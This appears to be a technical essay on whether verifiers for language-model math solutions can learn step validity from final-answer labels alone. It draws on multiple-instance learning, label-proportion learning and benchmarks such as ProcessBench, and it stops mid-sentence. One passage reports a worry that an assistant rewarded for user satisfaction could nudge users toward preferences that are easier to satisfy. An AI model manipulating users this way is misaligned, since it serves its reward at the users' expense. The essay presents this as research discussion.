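# Can process supervision be recovered from outcome labels alone?

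## What is being asked, and what a correct step means

A large language model usually writes its solution to a mathematics problem as a sequence of steps, each a line or short paragraph that builds on the ones before, and ends with a final answer. A verifier is a second model that scores what the first one wrote. Developers use verifiers to pick the best of several attempts at a problem and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens behaviour that scored well.

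Verifiers learn from labelled solutions. An outcome label marks whether a whole solution's final answer is correct. A step label marks whether a single step is valid given what precedes it. Researchers call training on outcome labels outcome supervision, and training on step labels process supervision. An outcome reward model (ORM) is a verifier that learns to predict the outcome label. A process reward model (PRM) is a verifier that scores each step, whatever labels it learned from.

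The question is whether a verifier trained only on outcome labels learns to judge the steps or learns only features that predict the answer. This matters because outcome labels are easier to collect. Where a reference answer exists, a program can compare two strings, but labelling steps takes a person who can follow the mathematics. For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind asked annotators to find the first major mistake in solutions to grade-school word problems. They discarded about a fifth of the data, because some annotators disagreed too often with the others and some problems were ambiguous, and kept 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI gathered about 800,000 usable step labels on 75,000 solutions from labellers who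 had passed a 30-question screening test. Even experts struggle with olympiad problems. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematics, showed each solution to three to five of them until three agreed, and still discarded about 30% of the solutions because too few annotators agreed.

Why pay for this at all, if the answers are right? One of the problems in Uesato and colleagues' study concerns a man who changes his face mask twice on every outing and goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use in two days? The model multiplied 3 by 2 and got six masks a day, which is fine. It then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2, and answered 12. The answer is correct, so the outcome label is "correct", and the second step is nonsense. (The researchers picked the example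 for its badness. It came from a model whose training had rewarded final answers only.)

A teacher could not show that solution to a pupil. Uesato and colleagues point out that wrong answers are easy to filter out, but filtering by answer misses wrong steps that lead to a right one. They also worry that, in the longer term, an assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction could gain by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its own merits, an action earns no extra reward if it later shifts the users' preferences. Lightman and colleagues likewise argue that step labels reward reasoning that people endorse, while outcomes are only a proxy for such reasoning. These arguments assume that the written steps are worth reading, but Uesato and colleagues caution that the steps may not match the computation inside the network.

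### Three things a verifier might recover

"Recovering" process supervision can mean quite different things, and much of the disagreement in this literature comes from sliding between them.

The least demanding target is a ranking of whole solutions that places those with right answers above those with wrong ones. A verifier could rank perfectly without evaluating any step, for example by solving the problem itself and comparing final answers.

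Success probability is the chance that a given model, continuing from a partial solution, reaches the right final answer. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, write it as

q_t = Pr(final answer is correct | x, s_1, …, s_t),

where x is the problem and s_1 to s_t are the steps so far. In practice researchers estimate it by sampling continuations and counting how many succeed. The quantity depends on who is continuing: swap in a stronger model and q_t rises, though not a word of the partial solution has changed.

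Step validity is whether a step is correct in itself, whatever happens afterwards. It is what human annotators try to mark.

Suppose a 64-litre tank contains 16 litres, and a model that is bad at reducing fractions is asked what fraction of the tank is full, in lowest terms. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Step | Valid? | Success probability after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The tank is 16/64 full. | Yes | 0.3 |
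| 2. Cross out the 6 above and the 6 below, which leaves 1/4. | No | 0.95 |
| 3. The tank is 1/4 full. | Rests on step 2 | 1 |

Three verifiers can score this solution differently and each be correct for its own task. A verifier that ranks whole solutions should put it near the top, since the answer, 1/4, is right. A verifier that estimates the probability of success should give its lowest score to step 1, the only sound work in the solution, and a high score to the crossing-out. A verifier that checks validity should accept step 1 and stop at step 2.

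Researchers use the term "PRM" both for models that judge whether a step is correct and for models that estimate its chance of leading to a correct answer. Li and colleagues define the quality of a step as its success probability. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, define it as correctness and note that others use the same term for an estimate of eventual success. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, reserve the name for a model that judges the current step and call an estimator of future success a "value model". So a claim to have trained a PRM from outcome labels does little to answer the question unless we know which quantity its scores are meant to measure. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*,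 start from the same distinction, that a step can be wrong even if a correct answer can still be reached from it.

Validity is also imprecise. Zheng and colleagues count a step as wrong for a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misused concept or a missing justification, and leave the rest to the annotator's expertise. Lightman and colleagues' labellers could also mark a step negative for being unreasonable. The DeepMind instructions defined a major mistake as a step that states something incorrect or one after which the right solution cannot be reached "without undoing that step". The second half of that definition is partly about whether the solution can still succeed.

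Steps that come after a mistake are even harder to classify. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a solution that computes x = 2 where x should be 3, then does correct algebra with the 2. Researchers don't agree on whether those later steps are valid, so most label only up to the first error, the earliest invalid step in a solution.

### The simplest link between steps and answers

To get from outcome labels to step validity, one needs some assumption that ties them together. The simplest is that the final answer is right exactly when every step is valid. Write Y_t = 1 if step t is valid and 0 if it is not, and D = 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a solution of T steps the assumption is

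D = Y_1 × Y_2 × … × Y_T.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, adopt it outright, on the principle that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link. They label partial solutions instead of isolated steps. A partial solution is faulty once it contains an error, and every extension of it stays faulty, so the first error is the step where the label changes to faulty.

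Under this assumption, a right answer shows that every step is valid. A wrong answer is much less informative. For a five-step solution, it rules out only one of the 32 possible patterns of valid and invalid steps, and the first error could be at any of the five steps. Lightman and colleagues say that outcome and step labels carry the same information on correct solutions, but that on incorrect ones a step label adds the location of the mistake.

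Fan and colleagues measure how far a task departs from a tight link between step labels and outcome with H(D | Y, R), the uncertainty that remains about the outcome given the step labels Y and the verifier's initial reading R of the solution. If the assumption holds exactly, this quantity is zero, and Y and R together determine the outcome. Many different sets of step labels may still be consistent with the same outcome, as the five-step case shows.

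The assumption fails in two ways. The first is when wrong steps lead to the right answer, as in the face masks example, where D = 1 although Y_2 = 0. A verifier trained as if the equation held learns to accept "there are 2 days in a day" as valid. Jia and colleagues treat such cases as one-sided label noise, in which faulty solutions are labeled as sound. These cases become more common as the problems get harder.

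The other failure is an error that the model later repairs. Models that reason at length often correct their own mistakes, so a solution can contain an invalid step and still end in a sound derivation of the right answer. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) labels a step incorrect if it builds on an earlier mistake ("error propagation") and correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a fresh, error-free approach ("error cessation"). The original mistake stays labelled incorrect. The labelling prompt in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) likewise counts a step as incorrect if later reasoning had to fix a flaw in it. Jia and colleagues instead propose deleting whatever the model has retracted and judging only the derivation that remains. The equation then holds, but it no longer covers the deleted text.

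Both failures make it unsafe to infer from a right answer that every step is valid. It is much safer to infer from a wrong answer that some step is invalid, since the final answer is part of the last step. Zheng and colleagues did find solutions in which the answer disagreed with the reference but annotators found no error, though these were under 1% of cases and were discarded.

### What it means for outcome labels to settle the matter

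A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it uniquely, so someone with unlimited data could in principle work it out. The data here are problems, written solutions and outcome labels.

Success probability passes this test almost by definition. Among all the solutions a model writes that begin with the same two steps, the share that end in a right answer is, given enough solutions, the model's probability of success from those steps. This requires no assumption about whether the steps are valid. An ORM that outputs a prediction after every step estimates this probability, as Uesato and colleagues say of theirs. If its scores agree with human step labels, the most likely reason is that success and validity are correlated in those solutions. A ranking of whole solutions by correctness is also identifiable, because the outcome label is what is being ranked.

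The data never include step validity, so whether it can be recovered depends on the linking assumption and on which solutions occur. Suppose two doubtful steps, A and B, always appear together in solutions whose other steps are sound, and the answer is always wrong. A, B or both could be invalid, and more solutions of the same kind would not settle which. If a right answer guarantees that every step is valid, a single solution that contains B without A and reaches the right answer would show that B is valid and A is invalid. Without that guarantee, the solution may be another face-mask case, and the question remains open.

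Identifiability is separate from whether there is enough data and whether training finds the answer. The informative solution, with B and without A, might exist in the distribution but turn up only once in ten million samples. Training can also produce a network that fits the outcome labels well but has learned a different rule, or it can stall before reaching the best rule. For their own method, Jia and colleagues prove a theorem about the best possible verifier under unlimited data, and state that it does not establish that training reaches that verifier.

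Verifiers start as language models already trained on a lot of mathematics. When several ways of judging steps fit the outcome labels equally well, a verifier may still adopt the correct one because of arithmetic it learned in that earlier training. It would then judge steps correctly, but it would be wrong to attribute that ability to the outcome labels.

### How researchers measure success

Two tests recur in this literature. The first is best-of-N, in which one model samples N solutions to each problem, the verifier scores them, and the tester checks the final answer of the highest-scoring one. The result is the share of problems on which that answer is right. A PRM needs a rule for combining its step scores into one score per solution. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct. Others use the lowest step score.

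Best-of-N does not evaluate individual steps. A verifier that picks the face-mask solution gets full credit, as does one that gives every intermediate step the same score and reacts only to the last line. Zhang and colleagues raise both objections to using best-of-N as the only test of a PRM. Zheng and colleagues note that the score also depends heavily on the model that writes the candidates, since any verifier fails when all N answers are wrong and succeeds when all are right. Good selection is therefore evidence that a verifier can rank solutions, but only weak evidence that it can locate errors.

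ProcessBench, the benchmark that Zheng and colleagues built, tests location directly. It has 3,400 solutions by twelve different models to problems that run from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad level. For each one the verifier must name the earliest wrong step or declare that there is none. Let a_f be its accuracy on faulty solutions, where only the exact step counts as a hit, and a_c its accuracy on fault-free ones. The score, ProcessBench F1, is their harmonic mean:

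F1 = 2 × a_f × a_c / (a_f + a_c).

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two scores. A verifier that never reports an error scores 100 on fault-free solutions and 0 on faulty ones, so its harmonic mean is 0, while a plain average would be 50. A verifier that scores 90 on fault-free solutions and 20 on faulty ones gets about 33. A solution counts as faulty if it contains an invalid step, even if its final answer is right, so a verifier that checks only answers loses points on solutions that reach the right answer through invalid steps.

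The benchmark stops at the first error, so it cannot test whether a verifier recognises a later repair. Many verifiers also output a number between 0 and 1 for each step, so the tester must choose the cut-off below which a step counts as wrong. Jia and colleagues choose the cut-off for several of the methods they compare by maximising F1 on one of the benchmark's four parts. That choice uses human step labels, which may slightly raise the score of even a verifier trained on outcome labels alone.

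## Multiple-instance learning: what a yes-or-no label on a group reveals about its members

Learning about individuals from a label on their group is a much older problem than judging chains of reasoning. *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (Sabato and Tishby, 2011) traces it to drug design in the 1990s. A molecule can take many shapes, and it binds to a target site if at least one of them fits. An experiment shows that the molecule binds, but not which shape fits.

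Researchers call the molecule a bag and its shapes instances. Only the bag's label is known. Under the standard multiple-instance assumption, a bag is positive if it contains at least one positive instance and negative otherwise. Multiple-instance learning is the task of learning from such bags.

"Positive" means that the thing one is looking for is present, as in a medical test. In reasoning, that thing is an error. A solution is then a bag, an invalid step is a positive instance, and a wrong answer makes the bag positive. Write Z_t = 1 if step t is invalid and W = 1 if the final answer is wrong. The assumption becomes

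W = max(Z_1, …, Z_T),

which is the product rule D = Y_1 × … × Y_T with the labels reversed. Jia and colleagues use this match to bring results about bags to bear on verifiers.

Under the assumption, a right answer determines the label of every step. A wrong answer gives less information about each step, especially in a long solution. Suppose a model gets each step wrong 5% of the time, independently of the other steps. Its ten-step solutions then fail 40% of the time, and a random step in a failed solution is invalid with probability 0.05/0.40, or about 12%. Its 50-step solutions fail 92% of the time, and a random step in a failed one is invalid with probability 5.4%, barely above the 5% expected without seeing the answer. *Shape of Thought* (2025), which examines how models learn from solutions with wrong answers, likewise treats such solutions as mixtures in which many steps may be correct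 and reusable.

### If the steps are independent

Blum and Kalai (1998), in *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples*, show that the hidden labels can still be learned if every instance in every bag is drawn independently from the same distribution. They do this by reducing the problem to a more familiar one.

Take one step at random from each solution and give it the solution's outcome label. An invalid step always gets the label "failed", because its presence makes the answer wrong. A valid step gets the label "failed" whenever at least one of the other T − 1 steps is invalid. If the error rate is p, this happens with probability

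1 − (1 − p)^(T − 1).

Independence makes this probability the same for every valid step. The result is an ordinary data set of labelled steps in which some valid steps are mislabelled at random and no invalid ones are. Theorists call this one-sided random noise. Blum and Kalai proved that any class of rules that an algorithm can learn efficiently under such noise is also learnable from bags. (An algorithm "learns" a class if, given enough examples, it will very probably return a rule with a small error rate.) Learnability under this noise is not a very restrictive condition. According to Diochnos, Sloan and Turán (2012), every problem known to be efficiently learnable from clean labels is also known to be learnable under one-sided noise, although nobody had proved that this must be so.

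The table below gives the chance that a step is in a failed solution, for a model with a 5% error rate. The last two rows replace the strict assumption with a 30% chance that each invalid step is harmless, meaning that the final answer is still right if nothing else goes wrong.

| | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Valid step, every error fatal | 37% | 92% |
| Invalid step, every error fatal | 100% | 100% |
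| Valid step, 30% of errors harmless | 27% | 83% |
| Invalid step, 30% of errors harmless | 78% | 95% |

When errors are fatal and solutions have ten steps, most copies of a valid step carry the right label, so even a learner that takes the labels at face value will do reasonably well. With 50 steps, it would mark everything as invalid, because "failed" is the more likely label for valid and invalid steps alike. A learner that accounts for the noise being one-sided can still succeed, because only valid steps appear in solutions with right answers, but it needs more examples. If a valid step is of a kind the learner can recognise whenever it recurs, the chance that its first three appearances are all in failed solutions is about 5% when solutions have ten steps. With 50 steps, it takes 36 appearances to bring that chance down to 5%.

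When some errors are harmless, one right answer no longer shows that a step is valid, so the learner has to compare rates. In the shorter solutions these are still far apart, at 27% and 78%. But this calculation treats every invalid step as equally likely to be harmless, which is a favorable assumption. If a particular kind of error never affects the answer, like the statement in Uesato and colleagues' example that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day", it appears in failed solutions exactly as often as a valid step does, and counting more solutions won't separate the two.

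Jia and colleagues tested how well their own training method tolerates mislabelled solutions. They started from human-annotated solutions, half of them with errors, and labelled each solution by whether it contained one. They then replaced up to 20% of the sound solutions with faulty ones that kept the label "correct". The verifier's average ProcessBench F1 fell slightly, from 64.3 with clean labels to 62.0 at the highest noise level. However, they don't report choosing errors that leave the answer intact. If the injected errors were ordinary ones, the verifier was also trained on the same kinds of error labelled "incorrect" in the other half of the data, which would not happen with the face-mask kind of error.

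### If some steps always occur together

Steps in a solution are not independent draws, and neither are most instances in other applications. Doran and Ray (2016), in *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions*, replaced independence with a much weaker requirement. For an instance x, let

c(x) = Pr(the bag is positive | x is in it).

A positive instance has c(x) = 1, by the standard assumption. Doran and Ray require that every negative instance have c(x) ≤ 1 − γ for some fixed γ > 0, so at least a fraction γ of each valid step's appearances must be in solutions with right answers. If errors are fatal in the example above, γ is 0.63 for ten-step solutions and 0.08 for 50-step ones. Doran and Ray prove that, under this condition, an algorithm can learn accurate labels for instances, however strongly the instances in a bag depend on each other.

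They also show that ordinary supervised learning can rank the instances. Each instance takes its bag's label, and the learner estimates c(x). Positive instances rank at the top because their c(x) is highest. A verifier trained this way on steps could still order them by how likely they are to be wrong, even in the 50-step case where its yes-or-no classifications are useless.

The theorem allows a positive bag to contain only negative instances, as when the answer check rejects a sound solution. But it requires that negative bags contain no positive instances, so it doesn't cover solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps.

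Doran and Ray's example shows why negative instances must sometimes appear in negative bags. A program has to learn what a spoon looks like from photographs marked only as containing a spoon or not. If every photograph with a spoon also shows a fork, and forks never appear without spoons, the program cannot determine which object is the spoon. Sabato and Tishby give a simpler counterexample, in which every bag contains a positive and a negative instance, so all the bags are positive and the labels carry no information about which instance is which.

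As an example in reasoning, suppose a model writes "Let us simplify the equation" whenever it is about to divide both sides of an equation by something that might be zero, and only then. Suppose also that such divisions are its only mistakes, and that they always lead to a wrong answer. The equation x² = 3x has two real solutions, 0 and 3. When asked how many there are, the model produces the three steps below, and two verifiers score each step for error.

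| Step | Valid? | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Let us simplify the equation. | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| 2. Dividing both sides by x gives x = 3. | No | 1 | 0 |
| 3. So there is one solution. | Rests on step 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest score in the solution | | 1 | 1 |

Verifier A flags the division and verifier B flags the harmless phrase. If the highest step score is the prediction for the whole solution, both predict failure here and success for every solution that contains neither. Both fit all the outcome labels perfectly, and would even with unlimited data. On a test such as ProcessBench, A would find the first error in every faulty solution, but B would always pick the line before it.

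Real models are unlikely to be so regular in their phrasing. The same problem more often comes from the consequences of the error. Once a solution has computed 2 where the value should be 3, every later line that relies on the 2 can appear only in solutions that contain the mistake. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026), a study of how verifiers locate errors, stresses that the first visible inconsistency may come later than the step that caused it. A miscount in step 2 might go unnoticed until step 5 gives an answer of three and a half children. When a miscount leads to an impossible result like this, a verifier that flags the result predicts the outcome as well as one that flags the miscount, and the impossible result is easier to spot.

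Outcome labels can still teach a learner to judge whole solutions. Sabato and Tishby use their counterexample to explain why they study only how to predict the label of a new bag, not the labels of its instances. For that task, the number of labelled bags a learner needs grows only logarithmically with bag size, even if the instances depend on each other in arbitrary ways. They also give a general algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the bag size, provided that some method can learn single instances with one-sided errors. This guarantee doesn't cover every class of rules. For one simple class, in which an instance is positive if each of its measurements falls within a set range, they cite a proof that learning a rule of that form efficiently in both the bag size and the number of measurements would require the complexity classes RP and NP to be equal. The bag classifier that their algorithm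 returns need not correspond to any rule for single instances, so an outcome reward model can be excellent at ranking solutions without containing a rule for judging steps.

### How a verifier combines its step scores

The theorems so far concern what the data can reveal. Jang and Kwon (2024), in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, study the design of the network instead. Modern methods compute features for each instance and then pool, or combine, the features or scores based on them into one prediction for the bag. Jang and Kwon ask which kinds of pooling ensure that a method that predicts bags well also predicts instances well.

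| Pooling | How it reaches a prediction for the bag | Learnable for instances, according to Jang and Kwon |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | Scores each instance from its own features, then averages the scores or takes the highest | Only if the instances are independent |
| Embedding | Averages the features (or takes their maximum), then scores the result | No |
| Attention | Adds up the features with learned weights, then scores the result | No |
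| Additive | Multiplies each instance's features by a learned weight, scores each, then adds up | No |
| Conjunctive | Scores each instance from its own features, then adds up the scores with learned weights | Yes |

The learned weights depend on the whole bag. Jang and Kwon's main requirement is that the best achievable risk for bags equal a weighted sum of the best achievable risks for the separate instances,

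inf R_bag = Σ α_i · inf R_i, with Σ α_i = 1,

where risk means expected loss and inf means the lowest value that any allowed rule can reach. From this they derive a restriction on the scores. The rule that scores an instance may use that instance's features and nothing else, and information about the rest of the bag may enter only through the weights. Embedding, attention and additive pooling all break the restriction, because features of the whole bag feed into what gets scored.

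This is sensible, whatever one makes of the formal argument. A scorer that sees the whole bag can work out the bag's label and assign it to any instance without increasing the training loss. In the table of steps above, verifier B at least had to rely on a phrase in the step itself, whereas a scorer with access to the whole solution could assign a 1 to step 3, or to every step.

Jang and Kwon's experiments fit this account. Each bag held ten images of handwritten digits, and its label depended on which digits were present (a 3 together with a 5 gave one label, a 1 without a 7 another). A standard attention-pooling method scored 0.84 on bags and 0.32 on instances, measured by F1 averaged over the classes. TransMIL, which passes the instances through a transformer before pooling, had the best bag score in that comparison, 0.85, and the worst instance score, 0.22. Conjunctive pooling scored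 0.79 on bags and 0.64 on instances. The experiment doesn't test the spoon-and-fork problem, because the images in each bag were selected at random and no digit always appeared with another.

The theorems are weaker than they look because of how the paper defines risk for an instance. Jang and Kwon describe their data as instances with "their respective labels", but each training pair consists of an instance and its bag's label, and the definition of instance risk also uses the symbol for the bag's label. Under a literal reading, a method is "learnable for instances" if it comes close to the best possible prediction of the bag's label from one instance, not of the instance's own hidden label. In the 50-step example, the best yes-or-no guess about the outcome from any single step is "failed", so a verifier that marks every step as invalid would meet the definition.

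Several of the proofs then switch to the instances' own labels. The proof for instance pooling replaces the loss on the bag's label with a sum of losses on instance labels without justifying the replacement. It also moves a minimum inside an average, which is not valid in general. The positive theorem for conjunctive pooling cannot be about hidden labels, because it is supposed to cover bags with arbitrary dependence, including Sabato and Tishby's counterexample. All the bags in that counterexample are positive, so predicting their labels is trivial and Jang and Kwon's starting assumption holds, but no way of combining scores can recover a distinction that the labels don't contain.

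So conjunctive pooling removes one way a network can label a group without classifying its instances. The digit experiments suggest this helps in practice, but it doesn't make the hidden instance labels identifiable.

### Transformers, prefixes and the last line

A verifier built on a language model is a transformer that reads a solution from left to right, so its features for step 5 already mix in steps 1 to 4. Jang and Kwon argue that recurrent networks cannot learn instance labels because they also carry information forward from one instance to the next. In an experiment on artificial web-traffic data, ranking quality for time points (maximum 1) fell from 0.68 to 0.52 when the scores used recurrent features, but rose to 0.71 when only the weights used them. If the argument holds for recurrent networks, it also holds for transformers.

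Taken literally, the restriction would rule out any sensible judge of reasoning, because whether a step is valid depends on what comes before it. "So x = 2" is valid after "2x = 4" but invalid after "2x = 6", and a verifier given only the step could not distinguish the two cases.

Jia and colleagues avoid the difficulty because their instances are prefixes, or partial solutions, each of which includes the problem. The score for prefix 5 can therefore use steps 1 to 5 but not step 6. A verifier that reads from left to right scores the early steps without access to the final answer, so it cannot base those scores on whether that answer is correct.

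The drawback of using prefixes is that the last one is the entire solution. It is faulty whenever any prefix is, so it alone determines the bag's label, and a verifier can ignore the others. Jia and colleagues observed this in a verifier whose prediction for a solution was the highest of its prefix scores, the most direct translation of the standard assumption. Averaged over 1,024 solutions with wrong answers, its error scores stayed near zero until the last step and then rose sharply, which meant it had turned into an outcome reward model. Its F1 on one part of ProcessBench rose early in training and later collapsed.

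In place of the maximum, they use a weighted average that leans towards high scores. If p_t is the predicted probability that prefix t contains an error, the prediction for the solution is

p̂ = Σ w_t p_t, where w_t = e^(p_t/α) / Σ_j e^(p_j/α).

This is close to the maximum when α is small and close to the plain average when α is large. For a ten-step solution whose first error is in step 4, with α = 0.2, a verifier that flags only the last prefix predicts failure with probability 0.943. One that flags prefixes 4 to 10 predicts it with probability 0.997, so its loss is lower. Flagging prefixes 1 to 3 as well would raise the probability to nearly 1, but those prefixes also begin solutions with right answers, where flagging them would greatly increase the loss. The best verifier therefore flags exactly the prefixes that never lead to a right answer.

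This is how Jia and colleagues can prove that the true labels are the unique optimum. The proof requires that, for valid prefixes, the probability of appearing in solutions with wrong answers divided by the probability of appearing in solutions with right answers stay below some constant M. This is Doran and Ray's condition applied to prefixes, with γ = 1/(1 + M). In the 50-step example, M would have to be at least 11. The proof also requires a small α, below one half even for the shortest solutions. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the verifiers in Jia and colleagues' main experiments, which use α = 1. They chose that value because it gave the highest F1 on one part of ProcessBench, and they describe the choice as a trade-off, since a very small α concentrates the training signal on a single prefix.

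When prefixes are the instances, Doran and Ray's c(x) is the probability that the answer will be wrong given the steps so far, or 1 − q_t, where q_t is the success probability. A verifier that gives each prefix its solution's label and minimises the instance risk that Jang and Kwon define will estimate success probability. Under the strict assumption, a prefix contains an error exactly when its success probability is zero, so that probability shows whether the prefix is valid. If some errors are harmless or the model can repair them, some faulty prefixes have a success probability above zero, and this exact rule no longer holds.

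The condition that Jia and colleagues call mild can also fail for valid prefixes. If a model never solves a certain problem, every valid opening looks as bad as a mistake, and M would have to be infinite. The model with the verbal habit breaks the condition too, because "Let us simplify the equation" is a valid step, but the prefix that ends with it never leads to a right answer.

Finally, the theorems concern the whole distribution of solutions, but in a finite sample a long prefix rarely occurs twice, because two attempts at the same problem may share an opening line and then differ in wording, order or method. A prefix that occurs once has an observed failure rate of either 0 or 100%, so the contrast between 37% and 100% never appears. Researchers can create repetitions by completing the same prefix many times. Otherwise the verifier has to pool evidence from different prefixes, and the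 outcome labels alone don't determine which ones it should treat as alike. The failure rates will point towards invalid moves if earlier training taught the verifier to group steps by the mathematical move they make, but if it groups them by phrasing or length, it will learn the failure rates of phrases and lengths instead.

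## Label proportions: what a fraction reveals about individual members

A wrong answer shows only that some step is invalid. A verifier could learn more if a grader reported how many steps were invalid. Learning from label proportions, a separate branch of machine learning, studies labels of this kind. The learner sees every instance in a bag and the fraction that are positive, but not which ones, and the goal is still to predict individual labels. In *Easy Learning from Label Proportions*, Busa-Fekete, Choi and colleagues (2023) give the example of a political analyst who knows how each district voted but not how any individual did.

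With Z_t = 1 for an invalid step, as before, the label of a solution with k steps is

f = (Z_1 + … + Z_k) / k.

Shukla, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Approach to Count-Based Weakly-Supervised Learning*, call the yes-or-no label strictly weaker than the fraction. Anyone who knows f also knows whether it is zero, but knowing that f is not zero doesn't give its value. For a five-step solution, a wrong answer leaves 31 possible patterns of valid and invalid steps, while f = 2/5 leaves ten.

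The gap widens as the number of steps grows. The table shows it in bits (one bit is the information in a fair coin toss) for a model that gets each step wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others.

| | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about all the step labels | 2.9 bits | 14.3 bits |
| Removed by a yes-or-no label | 1.0 bits | 0.4 bits |
| Removed by the fraction | 1.3 bits | 2.6 bits |

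Nearly every 50-step solution fails, so a failure label adds little information, but the number of errors varies considerably. Knowing the fraction of incorrect steps still leaves most of the uncertainty, because it doesn't show which steps are wrong. A learner has to work that out by comparing bags.

### Two kinds of step

Suppose a model's solutions contain arithmetic steps, of which it gets a share a wrong, and algebra steps, of which it gets a share b wrong. Some problems take three arithmetic steps and one algebra step, and others take one and three. Graders report that on average 20% of the steps are invalid in the mostly arithmetic solutions and 40% in the mostly algebraic ones:

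(3a + b) / 4 = 0.2

(a + 3b) / 4 = 0.4

The only solution is a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, so the two averages determine both error rates without any step labels.

If every solution had three arithmetic steps and one algebra step, the average would fix only the combination 3a + b = 0.8. Error rates of 0.1 and 0.5 would fit, but so would 0.2 and 0.2, or 0 and 0.8. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Aggregate Observations*, call such values observationally equivalent, and show that more data brings an estimate closer to the set of equivalent values but not necessarily to the true one. Lu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier*, prove a parallel result. Nobody can estimate an arbitrary classifier's error without bias from a single unlabelled set of examples, but two sets with different shares of positives make it possible. (Individual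 fractions hold a little more than their average does. If errors are independent, the number of errors per solution has variance 0.52 when the rates are 0.1 and 0.5, and 0.64 when both are 0.2.)

Yu, Choromanski and colleagues (2014) found the same-mix problem in census data in *On Learning from Label Proportions*. They trained a classifier on the share of high earners in each of a few groups, or bags, to predict whether a person earned over $50,000. Grouping people by household relationship gave five bags and an error of 18.6%, against 24.2% for a baseline that gave everyone their bag's majority label. Grouping by race also gave five bags, but the error was 24.0%, hardly better than the baseline's 24.3%. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the racial groups having very similar mixes of people, which made most of the bags redundant.

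Social scientists have used the two-equation method for decades. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) cites Goodman's 1953 version, ecological regression, which relates each neighbourhood's average outcome to its share of each group. The method depends on each kind of step having the same error rate in both sorts of solution. Suppose instead that the mostly algebraic problems are harder, and the model gets 40% of both algebra and arithmetic steps wrong there and 20% of both wrong elsewhere. The averages are still 0.2 and 0.4, so the equations still give a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, although algebra is no more error-prone than arithmetic within any solution. This mistake is called the ecological fallacy, and according to *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026), worry about it leads some practitioners to draw no conclusions from aggregate data at all.

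A verifier has more information than Goodman had, because it has every individual step and only the labels are aggregated. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) discusses the equivalent case in elections, where individual voters' characteristics are known but their ballots are secret, and describes identification results for this case as limited.

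### When pass-or-fail marks are enough

Now take the graders away and leave only outcome labels. If any error ruins the answer and errors are independent, a solution succeeds when all four of its steps are valid. The two success rates are then

(1 − a)³(1 − b) = 0.3645

(1 − a)(1 − b)³ = 0.1125

for the mostly arithmetic and the mostly algebraic solutions. Logarithms turn the products into sums:

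3 log(1 − a) + log(1 − b) = log 0.3645

log(1 − a) + 3 log(1 − b) = log 0.1125

These equations are linear in log(1 − a) and log(1 − b), and they again give a = 0.1 and b = 0.5. So under independence, pass-or-fail marks identify the same rates as fractions do, but the number of solutions needed differs. The next table shows how many solutions each kind of label needs for equal accuracy in large samples, relative to 1 for step labels, with equal numbers of solutions from the two mixes.

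| Label | To estimate a | To estimate b |
|---|---|---|
| A mark on every step | 1 | 1 |
| The fraction of invalid steps | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Pass or fail | 13 | 4.5 |

Longer solutions make this much worse. With 30 arithmetic steps and ten algebra steps, a solution would succeed about once in 24,000 attempts, so a learner would see almost only failures. The average fraction of incorrect steps would still be 0.2, and it would be easier to measure than before.

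Harmless errors bias the result rather than slow it down. If a random 30% of errors leave the answer intact, the logarithms give only the rates of fatal errors, 0.07 and 0.35, whereas a grader's fraction would also include the harmless ones.

Dependence between errors is a more serious problem. Suppose that a is still 0.1 and b is still 0.5, but the model either understands the algebra in a problem or gets every algebra step wrong, and it makes arithmetic errors only when it gets the algebra wrong. Both sorts of solution then succeed half the time. A learner who assumes independence would conclude that a and b are both about 0.16, even with unlimited data. The average fractions would still be 0.2 and 0.4, because an average of sums does not depend on whether the terms are independent, so the learner could still use them to find the right rates.

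The general theory also assumes independence. *A Universal Unbiased Method for Classification from Aggregate Observations* (Wei, Feng and colleagues, 2023) gives one formula for both yes-or-no labels and fractions. It weights the loss for each possible step label, valid or invalid, by that label's probability given the solution's label. Suppose three steps have error probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Given that at least one step is invalid, these become 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60. Given that exactly one is invalid, they become 0.14, 0.32 and 0.54. The weighted loss is right on average if the starting probabilities are correct, but in practice they come from the classifier being trained, so its mistakes can reinforce themselves. Zhang, Wu and colleagues make the same assumption and warn that it may fail when data arrive in groups, as the steps of a solution always do.

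### An unbiased loss for each step

Busa-Fekete and colleagues found a simpler correction that does not rely on the classifier's own guesses. Their bags contain k independent draws from one distribution, in which a share p of the instances is positive. Pick any step j. The number of invalid steps in its bag is

k f = Z_j + (the number of invalid steps among the other k − 1).

The other steps contribute (k − 1)p errors on average, whatever step j is. Subtracting that average leaves

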